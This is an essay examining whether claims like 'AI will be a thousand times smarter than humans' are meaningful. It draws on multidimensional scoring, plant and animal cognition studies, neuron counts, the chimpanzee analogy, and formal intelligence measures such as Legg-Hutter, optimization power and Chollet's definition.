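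By the lab's estimate at the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and had roughly reached skilled generalists on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but not experts, though in four of the lab's ten runs they were still below the average adult. The lab measured the fourth ability with older benchmarks that nobody had run on current models. The data covered only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark.

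### The objection from many dimensions

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. He saw minds as combinations of many kinds of thinking. He pointed out that a squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and that a calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. Kelly predicted that machines would exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

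Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but that doesn't make the comparison meaningless. "Healthier" also covers many things, from the heart to the joints, as D'Ambrosio and Hedden note in their work on multidimensional adjectives. Someone with a cold is still healthier than someone with the same cold and a broken leg.

Kelly's prediction is a separate claim, and it could be true even though "smarter" has a meaning. He supported it with an engineer's rule that one cannot optimize everything at once, but that rule applies when resources are fixed. With more computing power and training data, a developer can improve a model at both chess and translation, even if a model built only for chess would play better still. Kelly also observed that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That is better evidence, but few manufacturers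 have had a reason to build such a machine, whereas AI companies compete to sell models that can do everything.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel developed the objection more carefully. They reject the common picture in which AI starts out narrow, becomes as general as a human, and then becomes superhuman. They call human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman feats with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Such a system could become extremely capable without ever resembling a human. They credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with warning that people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign of what is coming may be caught off guard.

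Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is that giving a mind one score requires someone to list the types of task, decide how much each counts, and choose a formula to combine the results. One scheme might yield an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would yield something very different. Choosing tasks that people care about does not solve the problem, since it would be equally reasonable to choose tasks that matter to dolphins, such as echolocation, which humans would fail. IQ does not solve it either, because IQ tests at best correlate with broader abilities in a single species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are similarly cautious about AI's mistakes. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

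The argument about weights seems correct, and it is a strong objection to measuring intelligence with any single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they predict that people will probably stay ahead of AI in some areas because AI is built so differently. The different design is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but AI could still be better than people in every area, by a lot in some and a little in others.

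### Dominance

In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. They concede that if one sibling is better at composing music and the other at writing novels, it may be hard to say who is smarter. But if one is better at one skill and the other at two thousand, they think it is silly to insist that the two are equally smart. They argue that to foresee the effects of AI, we need only see that it is getting better at more and more skills and will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

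One agent is most clearly ahead of another when it dominates, meaning that it is at least as good at every ability compared and better at one or more. Dominance requires no weights, since any scheme that gives every ability a positive weight will rank the dominant agent first. It also requires no units. If Ann beats Ben at chess, algebra and French, she stays ahead however the three scales are renumbered, as long as the order of scores is kept. Because dominance depends only on order, it cannot show how many times more intelligent one agent is than another, just as the Mohs scale cannot show how many times harder diamond is than talc.

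Dominance also leaves many pairs unranked. Neither a chess program nor a person dominates the other, since the program is better at chess but cannot make a sandwich. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that the best AI models of August 2026 did not dominate experts, who were ahead on puzzles, nor did experts dominate the models. The lab projects that AI will overtake its top human groups on puzzles and on long practical tasks by the middle of 2028. If the projections are right, AI will dominate people on everything the lab measured except the outdated benchmarks, and the many-dimensions objection will not apply to those abilities.

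The example of the siblings describes near-dominance, which is less secure than full dominance because it depends on a count of abilities, and that count is as arbitrary as Thorndike's count of tasks. Splitting the loser's best skill into two thousand parts would make the two siblings look more evenly matched. One missing ability may also matter more than all the rest, as with a brilliant adviser who forgets every conversation overnight.

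Ranking agents by counting the abilities on which one beats another can even fail to give a consistent order. Suppose Ann scores 3, 2 and 1 on three abilities, Ben 2, 1 and 3, and Cat 1, 3 and 2. Ann beats Ben on two of the three, Ben beats Cat on two, and Cat beats Ann on two, so the ranking goes in a circle. Larger leads make such circles much harder to form. If each agent beats the next on at least 2,000 of 2,001 abilities, a circle needs at least 2,001 agents. Scores on an ability can't keep falling all the way around a circle, so for each ability, at least one agent must fail to beat the next. Each agent can fail on only one ability, so there must be at least as many agents as abilities. A lead as large as the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe therefore gives a reliable order in practice, provided both sides accept the list of abilities.

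### Combining abilities into one score

When each of two agents is better at something, ranking them requires a rule for trading one ability against another. Suppose agent A solves 1,000 sums a minute and translates 1 page a day, while agent B solves 10 sums a minute and translates 10 pages a day. Both abilities are measured on ratio scales. The simplest rule, the arithmetic mean, gives A 500.5 and B 10.

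If we measure translation in words instead, at 300 to the page, A scores 1,000 and 300, and B scores 10 and 3,000. The means become 650 and 1,505, so B is now ahead, although neither agent has changed. The geometric mean, which for two abilities is the square root of the product of the scores, avoids this reversal. A new unit multiplies both agents' geometric means by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

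| Rule | Unit of translation | A | B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Pages | 500.5 | 10 | A |
| Arithmetic mean | Words | 650 | 1,505 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | Pages | 31.6 | 10 | A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | Words | 548 | 173 | A |
| Geometric mean, weights ¼ and ¾ | Pages | 5.6 | 10 | B |
| Geometric mean, weights ¼ and ¾ | Words | 405 | 721 | B |

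With equal weights, A is 3.16 times as capable as B in either unit. But the weights are still a choice. If arithmetic counts for a quarter and translation for three quarters, A's score is 1,000^¼ × 1^¾ = 5.6 and B's is 10, which makes B 1.78 times as capable as A. B ranks higher whenever the weight on arithmetic is below one third, and no fact about the two agents determines whether it should be.

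The geometric mean also needs a true zero for each ability. If the zero for arithmetic were arbitrary, we could add 1,000 to both agents' arithmetic scores, and B would lead by 100.5 to 44.7 even with equal weights. But with true zeros, a zero on one ability makes the whole score zero. If echolocation were on the list, most people would score zero overall.

Real abilities are harder to combine than these two, because some have only an order and others have units but no true zero. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examined this problem for concepts in general, such as how democratic a country is. They started from a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about dimensions that people cannot compare with one another. She required a rule that ranks every pair, whatever the scores, and uses nothing but the scores. An agent ahead on every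 dimension must come first, tiny changes must not overturn a clear lead, and any rescaling that a dimension's scale permits must leave the ranking alone. She proved that under any such rule one dimension, or one group of comparable dimensions, decides everything and the rest count for nothing. (The geometric mean escapes because it handles only positive scores, whereas the theorem allows negative ones too.)

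If we had to accept all of Khmelnitskaya's conditions, "smarter overall" would make little sense. Hedden and Nebel think the mistake is her condition about rescaling. A translator's score can double because the translator now does twice as much, or because someone has started counting half-pages instead of pages. Khmelnitskaya's condition treats these two cases alike. A ranking should ignore the change of unit, but there is no reason for it to ignore the real improvement.

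This also explains the reversal in the table. The first arithmetic mean in effect gave one page a day the same weight as one sum a minute. Switching to words gave that weight to one word a day, which made a page count 300 times as much. A would have kept its lead if the exchange rate had been converted along with the unit. So the arithmetic mean is a legitimate rule once someone has fixed the exchange rate. At one sum to the page, A is about 50 times as capable as B, and at 300 sums to the page, B is 2.3 times as capable as A. Hedden and Nebel do not say what the rate should be for any concept, and they doubt that one method would suit every concept.

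The choice of weights would not matter if every ability had a true zero and a unit, and a machine scored at least a thousand times as high as the best human on each. Every weighted mean, arithmetic or geometric, would then put the machine at least a thousand times ahead, and "a thousand times smarter" would be a fair description for that list of abilities. This condition is far stronger than dominance, and for some abilities no machine could meet it. If a good speller gets 98 words in 100 right, for example, a perfect speller gets only two more.

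## Comparing humans with trees, ants and chimpanzees

Instead of giving a number, many forecasters predict that AI will be to people as people are to chimpanzees, ants or trees. To use the comparison with trees as a measure, we would need to know how much smarter a person is than a tree, and researchers do not even agree on whether a plant can learn. The comparison seems safer than a multiple because nobody doubts that the person is smarter.

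### Whether plants can learn

The best-known evidence for learning in plants comes from garden peas. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) adapted the method Ivan Pavlov used to teach dogs to expect food when they heard a metronome. Each of 45 seedlings grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe with a small fan and a blue light attached to its arms. Training took nine two-hour sessions over three days. In each session the fan blew alone for an hour, the fan and light ran together for half an hour, and the light shone alone for the last half-hour. Some seedlings always had the fan and light in the same arm, and the others always had them in opposite arms. The light kept changing sides, so only the fan's position indicated where the light would appear next.

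On the fourth day, when the seedlings reached the fork, the light stayed off. The 19 control seedlings had no fan either, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last shone. For the other 26, the fan was placed so that a plant that had learned the connection between fan and light would grow into the opposite arm. Of the plants trained with fan and light in the same arm, 62 per cent grew towards the fan, and of those trained with them in opposite arms, 69 per cent grew away from it.

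That makes 17 plants out of 26, and 26 coin tosses would give a result at least that good about one time in twelve. The evidence for learning therefore comes mostly from the contrast with the control plants, none of which grew that way. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, pointed out that the fan might have caused this contrast merely by disturbing the plants' growth towards the light, which would make them grow at random. But in a second experiment, Gagliano's team again found a majority growing towards the fan, though only among plants trained during their daytime.

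Markel repeated the first experiment with many more plants, counting 203 in the same four groups. Someone otherwise uninvolved in the work scored them without knowing each plant's group. The fan made no significant difference. Chance alone would produce differences as large as Markel's more than a third of the time. The control plants also showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light.

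Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) responded to that last result in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*. They argued that light had failed to attract Markel's plants in the first place, perhaps because stray light filled the small growth chamber. Such plants couldn't learn to link another cue with light, just as a dog that doesn't salivate at food can't learn to salivate at a metronome. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Markel answered that the original result was the surprising one, since an hour of light barely begins to bend seedlings of thale cress, a standard laboratory plant. Markel did not rule out that peas can learn. Another laboratory has also tried to repeat the experiment, and in *A case study of learning in plants*, Ponkshe, Calvo and colleagues listed 11 problems that anyone attempting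 it must deal with.

Other work leaves the question open. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave mimosa plants two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark hours before a lit day than before an unlit one, but Vishton and Bartosh want a replication with more controls. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, concludes that plant biology does not support intelligence in the strong sense of conscious or deliberate problem-solving, though some plants may meet a weaker definition of cognition.

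### Zero, or a multiple that depends on the count

If a tree has no intelligence, then we are not a thousand or even a billion times smarter than a tree, because any multiple of zero is zero. It also follows that no AI could exceed us by the same ratio as we exceed trees. Our intelligence is not zero, so however capable the AI was, its intelligence divided by ours would be a finite number.

If instead Gagliano's team is right and a plant has a little intelligence, we can compare a pea seedling with a person who learns the same task, always chooses correctly, and takes a second to do it.

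| What we count | Pea seedling | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Correct choices above chance | 15 points | 50 points | 3.25 |
| Time to choose | About a day | A second | 86,400 |
| Words known | 0 | Tens of thousands | None |

All of these figures are correct, and the experiment gives no reason to choose any one of them as the ratio of intelligence. The largest is a ratio of speeds, like Lovelock's factor of 10,000 between people and plants. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, argue that a test for people, animals, plants and machines should set them all the same task and adapt the interface to each. The pea experiment did this, with sessions that lasted hours because plants respond slowly. But if we slow a test down to suit a plant, it would be odd to then count the plant's slowness as a lack of intelligence.

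### Tests across animal species

Animals are easier to test than plants. For *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals from 36 species two problems. In one, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in from the side, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing at the food it could see. In the other, the animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move the food to another place and had to look there. Absolute brain volume predicted a species' success better than anything else the researchers examined.

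Later work has made it less plausible that species can be ranked on a single scale by brain volume, as this result suggested. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match the apes on this kind of problem, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the problem with the moved food, and that brain size predicted performance only among them.

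It is also unclear what the two problems measure. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Michael Beran welcomed the data but denied that they show how self-control evolved. Holding back a useless movement is different from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, and parrots are good at waiting for the larger reward. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that parrots' poor results on the cylinder task reflect a flaw in the task rather than poor self-regulation.

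In the 1980s, the British psychologist Euan Macphail had turned this sort of doubt into a general argument. When a fish fails a problem that a monkey solves, the fish may see the objects badly, lack a way to handle them, or not want the reward. Macphail thought nobody had ruled out such explanations, and concluded that no difference in intelligence had been proven among non-human vertebrates. He set humans apart because of language. His conclusion is probably too strong, but a failed test is certainly only weak evidence of low intelligence.

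In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected to the ladder on which psychologists often arranged fish, rats, cats, monkeys and people, as if each were an earlier stage of the next. Living species are the tips of a branching tree, and no human ancestor was a cat or a rat. This is a good reason not to read a ranking of living species as the history of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out ranking them by intelligence, just as it doesn't rule out ranking them by running speed.

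*A Modular Mind* cites studies in which one general factor accounted for 23 to 44 per cent of the variation among mice, close to the human figure. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed such work in *The evolution of general intelligence* and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, though they thought the interpretation still needed checking. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that the factor is a statistical abstraction, not a trait that could have evolved. Whoever is right, the factor describes how mice differ from other mice, so, like the human factor, it cannot provide a common scale for ranking mice and people. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, listed the ranking of species among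 their concerns about the review.

### Counting neurons

Counting neurons avoids the problems of testing and gives a scale with a true zero. Neuroscientists such as Suzana Herculano-Houzel have estimated neuron counts for many species.

| Species | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion | About 7 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
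| Long-finned pilot whale | No figure here | 37 billion |

An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a person's, so ranking intelligence by total neurons would put elephants above people. People have far more neurons than elephants in the cortex, the outer layer on which much of our thinking depends, but the pilot whale has more than twice as many there as people do. That comparison is rough because researchers used a different method for the whale. We could keep refining the count until people came first, but then we would be choosing the measure to fit our belief that people are smartest.

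The ratio is larger for smaller animals. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons, so a person has about 340,000 times as many. A zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish, has around ten million, which gives a ratio of 8,600. If Son was counting neurons, his factor of 10,000 between people and goldfish is about right for a small fish but too high for a goldfish, whose brain is larger.

Intelligence also doesn't add up across animals the way neurons do. A colony of 340,000 ants has as many neurons as a person, and a leafcutter colony of five million has about fifteen times as many. Leafcutters farm fungus and build large nests, but they have not developed arithmetic.

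### How many times smarter than a chimpanzee?

Chimpanzees are the most useful comparison because they are so similar to us. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who are old enough to talk but have had no schooling. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden food, comparing amounts and using tools, the children and chimpanzees were both correct 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On tasks about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36 per cent.

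Results on individual tasks varied more. When the only way to get a reward was to pull it in with a stick, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of the children. When someone first demonstrated how to solve a puzzle, the children scored 86 per cent and the chimpanzees 10 per cent.

The battery has weaknesses as a scale. Humans designed and administered it, and Herrmann and colleagues warn that the percentages mean little in themselves, since an animal can succeed by guessing on some tasks but not others. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of apes, so either monkeys and apes are closer in ability than people think or the tasks do not separate them well. The human scores also come from toddlers. An adult would do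 much better than a chimpanzee on nearly all of these tasks, but it would be hard to separate the adult's own ability from the effects of years of instruction.

Another approach is to compare what humans and chimpanzees have built. People harvest about 600 quintillion joules of energy a year, or roughly 2,400 watts per person, on top of about 100 watts from food. Chimpanzees get a similar amount from food and use no other energy. There are also about eight billion people and perhaps 250,000 wild chimpanzees.

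| Measure | Human result divided by chimpanzee result |
|---|---|
| Fetching a reward with a stick (toddlers) | 0.3 |
| All physical tasks (toddlers) | 1.0 |
| All social tasks (toddlers) | 2.1 |
| Neurons in the brain | 3 |
| Learning a solution by watching (toddlers) | 8.6 |
| Energy use per individual | 25 |
| Energy use of the whole species | 800,000 |
| Books written | No ratio |

The question of how many times smarter a human is than a chimpanzee therefore has no single answer, even though researchers have compared the two species very closely. Estimates based on brains and behaviour are small, while those based on what people have built are enormous, and something other than brain size must explain the difference.

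### Language and accumulated culture

A hundred thousand years ago, people had brains about as large as ours. They had fire and stone tools but no farms, cities or engines, and there were probably fewer of them than there are people in a large city today. People then used only slightly more energy than chimpanzees did. They now use hundreds of thousands of times as much as chimpanzees, and bigger brains cannot be the reason for the change.

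Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes the growth to two things that chimpanzees lack. People have a symbolic language, in which they can state and pass on complex ideas, and they keep improving the tools that earlier generations left them. Each helps the other, since books help people build better telescopes, and people then correct the books using what they see. A person who grew up alone could not invent much of this, and even someone with a physics degree may not know how to make bronze.

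The results from toddlers fit this account, because the children's largest advantage was in learning from others. Herrmann and colleagues' cultural intelligence hypothesis is that people are born with special skills for learning from those around them, and that most other human abilities grow out of what they learn. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* suggests that humans and apes start from a similar level, since untaught children can come up with tool uses seen in wild apes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of peoples losing skills they had learned. According to a reader's summary under the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, some lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after they became isolated and their numbers fell too low.

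An individual human is considerably more intelligent than an individual chimpanzee, although some readers of the essay conclude that the difference is slight. Chimpanzees raised in human homes and taught sign language learned a hundred or so signs but nothing like a child's grammar, and no chimpanzee has learned physics from anyone. The human brain evidently makes it possible to take part in culture, and thousands of years of culture produced the rest of the human advantage. A threefold difference in neurons was associated with a vast difference in power because it crossed a threshold, so we can infer very little about the size of the difference in power from the size of the difference in neurons.

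### "AI is to us as we are to chimpanzees"

Written out in full, the analogy between AI and a less intelligent species X has four premises:

1. People are far more intelligent than X.
2. That is why people control what happens to X, and why X cannot understand what people do.
3. AI will be as far above people as people are above X.
4. A gap of that size has the same effects whoever is on either side of it.

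If all four are true, AI will control what happens to us, and we will not understand what it does. Yudkowsky and others have drawn the analogy with chimpanzees. Other versions use ants, usually to ask whether people would bother to trade with them or whether ants could have given people their goals.

People are more intelligent than chimpanzees, but intelligence alone does not explain why people control them. For most of human history, people had modern brains but did not control chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* also objects that the analogy rests on "a sample size of 1". Leopards and lions sometimes kill chimpanzees, which are presumably smarter, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest for their own purposes. The essay identifies no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a place dominates the others. Humans are the one species out of millions that has done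 so, possibly because of language and culture.

Predicting that AI will be *as far* above people as people are above chimpanzees requires a scale for comparing the two gaps, and the measures above give anything from 0.3 to 800,000 for the gap between people and chimpanzees. A forecaster can avoid the scale by defining the gap through its effects, so that "as far above us" means that AI will be able to do to us what we can do to chimpanzees. That prediction is clear, but the analogy can't support it, because the analogy now assumes that AI will have this power.

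Vinding mainly objects to the idea that equal gaps have equal effects. He argues that the step from chimpanzees to modern people went from zero to one, and that such a step cannot happen twice. Chimpanzees have no science, whereas we can already predict the motion of the planets so accurately that a smarter being could improve the prediction only slightly. Nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot understand anything abstract. People can, so on this view AI will not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

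This is a strong argument about understanding but a much weaker one about power. One society can overwhelm another even when both have language, tools and a long history of improving them. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000. The Sudanese commanders knew what guns were, and the two sides differed by a few decades of accumulated technology rather than by a basic ability that only one of them had.

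More such steps may still be ahead. Someone living 50,000 years ago, with language and tools but no writing, could have argued just as Vinding does that the great leap was over. Copying a trained mind could plausibly be another step, since people cannot do it at all. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as a reader of the essay points out, and the expert can pass on the skill only by teaching it slowly. An AI that has learned a skill can be running in a thousand places within minutes.

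The essay questions whether getting much better at something, as AI might at accumulating knowledge, matters as much as becoming able to do it at all. We can't settle this by studying chimpanzees, because comparing them with humans only shows what happened at one threshold.

### What the tree adds

Chimpanzees share a good deal with us. They follow our gaze, and when Herrmann's team hid a reward that only the experimenter could reach, they gestured towards the right cup about as often as the children did (74 and 72 per cent). A tree has no concept of a saw or a property line, cannot ask the owner to spare it, and responds so slowly that it is felled before it can react. Someone who says AI would be to us as we are to trees, rather than to chimpanzees, is therefore also claiming that we would share no concepts with it, that we could not communicate with it, and that it would act far too fast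 for us to react.

Of these claims, the one about speed is the most plausible. If a machine thought 10,000 times faster than a person, it would experience a one-minute remark as lasting about a week. Talking with us would be tedious but still possible, unlike talking with a tree. Merchants used to run businesses by letters that took weeks to arrive. Slow answers can also come from an intelligent person. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a woman with locked-in syndrome whom people assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realized that she could slowly spell out words by blinking.

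The other two claims fail for any AI that resembles today's. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with human concepts, and people communicate with them in ordinary language. A future system might develop concepts that we lack and not explain them to us. Even then, we could read what it wrote, run experiments on it and reason about its likely aims, none of which a tree can do.

Trees also had no part in designing people, whereas engineers choose what an AI learns from, what it is rewarded for and whether to switch it on. Engineers may choose badly, and they may later lose the ability to correct their mistakes.

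## Measures of intelligence defined for any agent

IQ tests and animal tests share a weakness in that people choose the tasks. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence without mentioning any species, so that the definition applies equally to a person, a crow or a program. Several of their definitions have something like a zero and a unit, so they are the best place to look for a meaning of "a thousand times smarter".

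### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they describe every problem as a game played in turns. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward, and then chooses an action. In one of their examples the environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and earns sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom and earns less than one that climbs.

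An agent's score combines its results in all such games:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen idealized computer, the reference machine. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that try simple explanations first.

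The weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so no score can exceed 1. If the best human scores *h*, nothing can be more than 1/*h* times as intelligent as that person. A machine could be a thousand times smarter only if the best human scored 0.001 or less. Nobody knows what people score, because no program can compute *K* exactly. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do much better than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

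In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that no agent can score exactly 0, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. Scoring close to the minimum is as hard as scoring close to the maximum, since an agent has to understand where rewards come from to avoid them all. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. The maximum score is 1, so no machine could then be twice as intelligent, by this measure, as a person who does better than random.

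We could instead measure from the random agent's score, 0.5. If a person scores 0.6 and a machine 0.9, the machine is 1.5 times as intelligent measured from 0, and four times as intelligent measured from 0.5. For a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent measured from 0.5, the person would have to score less than 0.0005 above random. So even with an exact formula, the multiple depends on where we choose to put zero.

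Another objection, from *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance in those below 100 determines nearly all of its score. The figure of 100 is rough, but because the weights have a finite sum, all the environments beyond some level of complexity must together add very little to the score. A machine that solved every problem beyond that level, including problems no human could solve, would score barely higher than an otherwise equal machine that solved none.

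### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging result concerns the reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, and the weights change with it. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which one choice of first action leads to full reward forever and the other to no reward ever. They then choose weights that give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total and all others the rest, which the definition allows.

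An agent that happens to start with the right action now scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores less than 0.001. If two agents differ only in their first move, their scores therefore differ by a factor of more than 999. If we give the environment 99.99 per cent of the weight, the factor is more than 9,999, which is about how far ahead of us Son expects ASI to be.

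Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of machine can reverse the order of agents. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the best expected reward according to the weights, gets the highest possible score. But an unlucky choice of machine can put AIXI close to the minimum, and another choice can put an agent that does nothing close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these contrived machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had conceded that scores depend on the machine, but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may be right about how agents rank, but the ratio between two agents' scores is more sensitive to the choice, because shortening one environment's description by 10 bits gives it about a thousand times as much weight. No one has found a rule that picks out the natural machines. We could require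 that a standard machine be able to imitate the new one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

### Optimization power

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure that needs no reference machine. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. To measure how well an agent has done this, we count the outcomes that it would have liked at least as much as the one it got, and compare them with all the outcomes that were possible:

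optimization power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a planner has to seat ten guests in a row. There are 3,628,800 ways to do it, and the planner prefers some to others. A seating in the best thousandth scores 10 bits. The single best seating scores 21.8 bits, and no planner, however intelligent, can score higher. Someone who seats the guests at random scores 1.4 bits on average.

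The perfect planner has 2.2 times as many bits as the one who reached the best thousandth, but has hit a target about 3,600 times smaller. Either number could support a claim about how much better the perfect planner is. A thousand times as many bits as the lower-scoring planner would be 10,000, which is more than anyone can score on this problem. A problem that allows higher scores doesn't necessarily require more intelligence. If we add up the bits from separate tables, a planner who seats a thousand tables gets a thousand times as many bits as one who seats a single table equally well.

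The count also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals of this kind, compares the result with a default, the outcome we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the guests would have sat beside their friends without any help, a seating that puts friends together counts for few bits.

Others have objected that the measure rewards results that require no thought. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a checkers program playing provably correct moves, which hits a tiny target every time but as mechanically as water running downhill. In a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), Richard Kennaway asked whether the unit should be bits per second, but noted that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would then raise its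 score a billionfold without making it intelligent.

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Legg and Hutter think efficiency should be left out of the definition. Their example is a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Its smaller brain wouldn't lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the person. A rat has about 200 million neurons, so dividing by neurons would make this one 430 times as intelligent as a human with the same abilities. A machine that matched a human brain's abilities on a fiftieth of a watt would be a thousand times as intelligent per watt. That would be a great feat of engineering, but it isn't what people fear or hope for from superintelligence.

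### Learning from less experience

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, argued that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by training it on enough data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations are from the old ones.

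Under this definition, a learner a thousand times as intelligent reaches the same skill with roughly a thousandth of the experience. If an ordinary learner needs 50 hours of practice to drive safely, this learner needs three minutes. This is one of the clearest meanings given to "a thousand times smarter", because practice time has a true zero and a unit.

Chollet's exact formula gives a smaller factor, because it divides by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two learners each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 990 units of experience, and the second needs 0.99, a thousandth as much. The sum falls from 1,000 to 10.99, so the second learner is about 91 times as intelligent. Even if it needed no experience at all, the factor would be only 100.

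Some skills also leave little room for improvement. If a person can learn a card game by watching three hands, no one can learn it from a thousandth as many, because that would be only 0.003 of a hand. And no intelligence can work out a stranger's randomly assigned phone number from a thousandth of its digits.

Learning efficiency does differ by large factors, but today people are the more efficient learners. A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair to the models, because they learned law, programming and dozens of languages from those tokens, and because evolution had already prepared the child to learn to speak. But it shows that a system can be capable without learning efficiently, so a machine could outperform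 every adult while remaining a much less efficient learner than any child.

### Levin complexity

The scoring of the ARC puzzles doesn't use Chollet's formula. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by how well humans did, and AI developers have largely solved several versions. A test for machines smarter than its designers needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who has solved the problem so far.

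A problem is hard when its solution is hard to find, so the complexity of an environment isn't the right measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. It takes a long program to describe, but it's as easy as a problem can be.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin supplied a way to measure this in 1973. Suppose we're looking for a program *p* that produces a given result. Write ℓ(*p*) for its length in bits and τ(*p*) for the number of steps it takes to run. The Levin complexity of the result is the smallest value, over all programs that produce it, of

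*Kt* = ℓ(*p*) + log₂ τ(*p*).

The formula comes from a search method that requires no prior knowledge of where to look. The searcher runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time. This finds *p* within about 2^ℓ(*p*) × τ(*p*) steps, and *Kt* is the logarithm of that number. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a *Kt* of 30 bits, so finding it takes up to about a billion steps, and each additional bit of *Kt* doubles that limit.

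### C-test ONE

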